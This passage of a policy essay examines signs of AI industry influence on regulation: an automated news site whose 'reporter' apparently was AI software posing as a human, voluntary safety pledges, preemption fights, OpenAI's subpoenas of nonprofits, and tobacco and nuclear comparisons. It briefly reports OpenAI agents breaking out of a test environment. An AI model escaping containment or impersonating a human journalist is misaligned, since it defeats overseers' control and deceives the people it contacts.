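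In April 2026 a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, asking him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the message to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concludes that Chen was software. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the same "reporter" had emailed it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

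Johnston's evidence for automation is strong. An AI detector classified only 3 of the site's 94 articles as written by people. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's public records also showed that a typical article went through all its automated checks in 44 seconds, and somebody usually published it about 10 seconds later. The checking software had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision.

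The evidence about who ran the site is moderately good. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, had written or shared two of them. The site also quoted him as an expert, and its articles favoured several of the firm's clients.

The link to the AI industry is much weaker. Novus lists as a client the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, and the site's AI articles repeated arguments that the network uses. But only about 15 percent of the articles concerned AI. Others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency, property groups and Republican Senate candidates, so several clients had as much motive to pay for the site, and Novus might have set it up at its own expense. The headline's claim that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it" goes further than this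 evidence supports. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Johnston also has a grievance against OpenAI, which had subpoenaed his organisation.

OpenAI did not respond to Futurism before publication. OpenAI and Leading the Future have since distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) acknowledges a responsibility to be clear about how the company advocates for its positions. It also says that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI and that the company does not direct Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that the statement left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's political chief, in setting up the network.

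The site had almost no readers and stopped publishing after Johnston exposed it, so it is very unlikely to have affected any law. The influencer campaign is stronger evidence of this sign.

### Codes, national laws and postponements

In 1989 a British tobacco company promoted voluntary agreements that it privately knew to be ineffective, to head off binding rules. In 2026 six technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they promised to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their tools do not hack other systems. At about the same time, the FRONTIER Act, which would impose binding duties, was before Congress.

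The timing fits the sign but has an obvious innocent explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July, and companies can sign an agreement in weeks, while Congress takes years to pass a law. OpenAI's executives were also calling for federal rules. Their critics point to the $25 million that Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future. OpenAI says the donation was personal, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation. Rozen also cites a New York Times report that the couple had withdrawn a pledge of another $25 million. The agreement will look more like a tactic if its signers start citing it as a reason not to legislate.

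The US cigarette law of 1965 is the model for weak national rules that displace stronger local ones. The ten-year bar on state AI rules proposed in 2025, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported (Fortune, 2025), clearly fits this pattern because it offered no federal safety duties in return. The 2026 House draft is harder to classify because its fines were in some respects heavier than those in the state laws it would override.

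The usual argument for a federal law that overrides state AI laws is that one rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. An observer can test a company's use of this argument by asking whether it would accept the strictest state's rule as the national one. A company that mainly wants uniformity should have fewer objections to that than one that wants weaker duties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called federal preemption "too blunt", though the bill his company circulated in October would have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

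The wording of a rule can reveal industry influence that records of meetings don't show. Japan's nuclear regulators asked the utilities to write the justification for sparing them a safety requirement. For AI, a researcher could collect companies' proposals, such as OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) and the leaked Anthropic bill, and search later drafts of laws for the same unusual phrases. The researcher would then discard any phrase that also occurs in an older statute. For example, the 2026 House draft has the same revenue and harm thresholds as a California law, so they may not have come from a company that proposed the same numbers.

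Even a real match between a law's wording and a company's proposal may be harmless, because legislators often ask companies for technical help. Senator Wiener openly credited Anthropic with some amendments to California's SB 1047, which let others judge them. An unacknowledged match would be more worrying, but no known study has looked for one across AI laws.

A postponement is the most visible sign and one of the hardest to interpret. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties after companies asked for a pause, but the technical standards were also late. If the EU postpones the duties again, beyond December 2027, after the standards are finished, late standards will no longer explain the delay. Pressure on enforcement budgets can also be a sign. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the US nuclear regulator's budget by a third unless it changed its methods. Nobody is known to have compared the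 staff and budgets of the offices enforcing AI laws with the number of companies they oversee.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

R.J. Reynolds subpoenaed the records of the physician Paul Fischer in the early 1990s, after his research showed that young children recognised the cartoon camel in its advertisements. OpenAI's critics saw a similar tactic in August 2025, when the company demanded documents from nonprofits that had opposed or criticised it.

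The demands arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. It also sponsored SB 53, the California safety bill then close to its final vote, and had only three employees (Fortune, *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally.

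*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man with legal documents knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma on 19 August. Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee. In a post that Fortune quoted, he wrote that he would gladly have said whether Musk funded him, but that OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring.

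At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, and six of them had no part in the Musk lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI sought information about donors and any communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The groups denied receiving money from Musk, and some reported that insurers had refused to cover them.

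Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding its newly active critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He said OpenAI was preserving evidence and had not sued Encode or Calvin, and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports his claim that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

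This reply is partly convincing. The dispute with Musk was serious, and *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two state attorneys general to investigate him in April 2026, weeks before the trial. Encode had taken a side, so OpenAI might well have asked about its funding even if it had no wish to frighten anybody.

That doesn't explain why the demands were so broad. Calvin said that his subpoena also sought his private messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case. Such requests are a heavy burden on a group with one or three employees, whatever the sender intends. OpenAI was at least indifferent to that burden, and some of its employees publicly questioned the tactic. It has not been proven that OpenAI meant to silence its critics. The pressure did not stop the bill, which became law in September,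 but it may have made other small groups more cautious.

The Acutus site also put personal pressure on a critic. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, for saying that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. It named the clients of his video production business and said Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Reporting his remark was fair, but contacting clients who had nothing to do with it could deprive him of his livelihood.

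### Which signs were visible in the tobacco case

In January 1954, an observer who knew all eight signs would have found little evidence of them. The cigarette companies said they were paying for their research committee, but not that a public relations firm ran it. They called for more research, but so did many scientists, and anybody could study smokers without the companies' permission. No federal safety rule was on the way for the companies to postpone, preempt or replace with a voluntary code.

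Much more was public by 1965. The companies had adopted a voluntary advertising code while the FTC was preparing its warning rule, and they were still disputing the hazard after the Surgeon General's report. Congress had delayed the FTC's rule and then replaced it with a weaker law that limited what states could do. The strongest signs, the companies' private assessments and their lawyers' efforts to hide or destroy documents, emerged only decades later, mainly through litigation.

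*The California Report* bases its main lesson from tobacco on this gap. It argues that policymakers and outside experts need access to what companies know about their products' risks, and that independent bodies must check the companies' claims, because disclosure alone did not stop the tobacco industry from misrepresenting evidence.

The lesson is sound, but in 1954 a duty to disclose would have produced little beyond Claude Teague's survey of published studies. From 1958 it would have revealed what the companies' own scientists believed, some thirty-five years before the lawsuits did. Companies might have responded by putting less in writing, which is one reason for independent checks.

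The California report is less persuasive when it suggests that openness also benefits companies, by sparing them lawsuits like those that cost cigarette makers at least $200 billion in the 25 years after 1998. By then the cigarette makers had been selling cigarettes for more than four decades since the Frank Statement, and concealment may well have been profitable. A company is unlikely to volunteer bad news, so the law has to require disclosure. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting whistleblowers.

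The California report states that it is not claiming AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Comparisons with nuclear technology need similar care. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four subjects Hatz identifies. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful throughout the economy, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, warn of failed policies, make ambitious proposals thinkable and show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

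That defence works well for generating ideas but less well for interpreting signs. Whether a sign points to distortion depends on how often honest and dishonest companies produce it, and those rates may differ between industries. Cigarette makers' private papers described a disease that was already killing people. AI developers' assessments are largely forecasts, on which honest colleagues can differ widely, so a contradiction between a private memo and a public speech would be weaker evidence of deceit. AI developers also disagree in public about regulation, which cigarette companies seldom did before the 2000s, so a judgement about "the industry" can be unfair to some of its members.

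Missing a sign may also have different consequences for AI. Most AI developers, unlike reactor builders, can sell their products without a licence, which is the position in which companies have most often benefited from delay. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He classes company influence as reversible, but thinks governments could almost never undo the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or advances that let people train one cheaply. If he is right, delaying rules by a year or two could do permanent damage even if the campaign behind the delay later collapsed.
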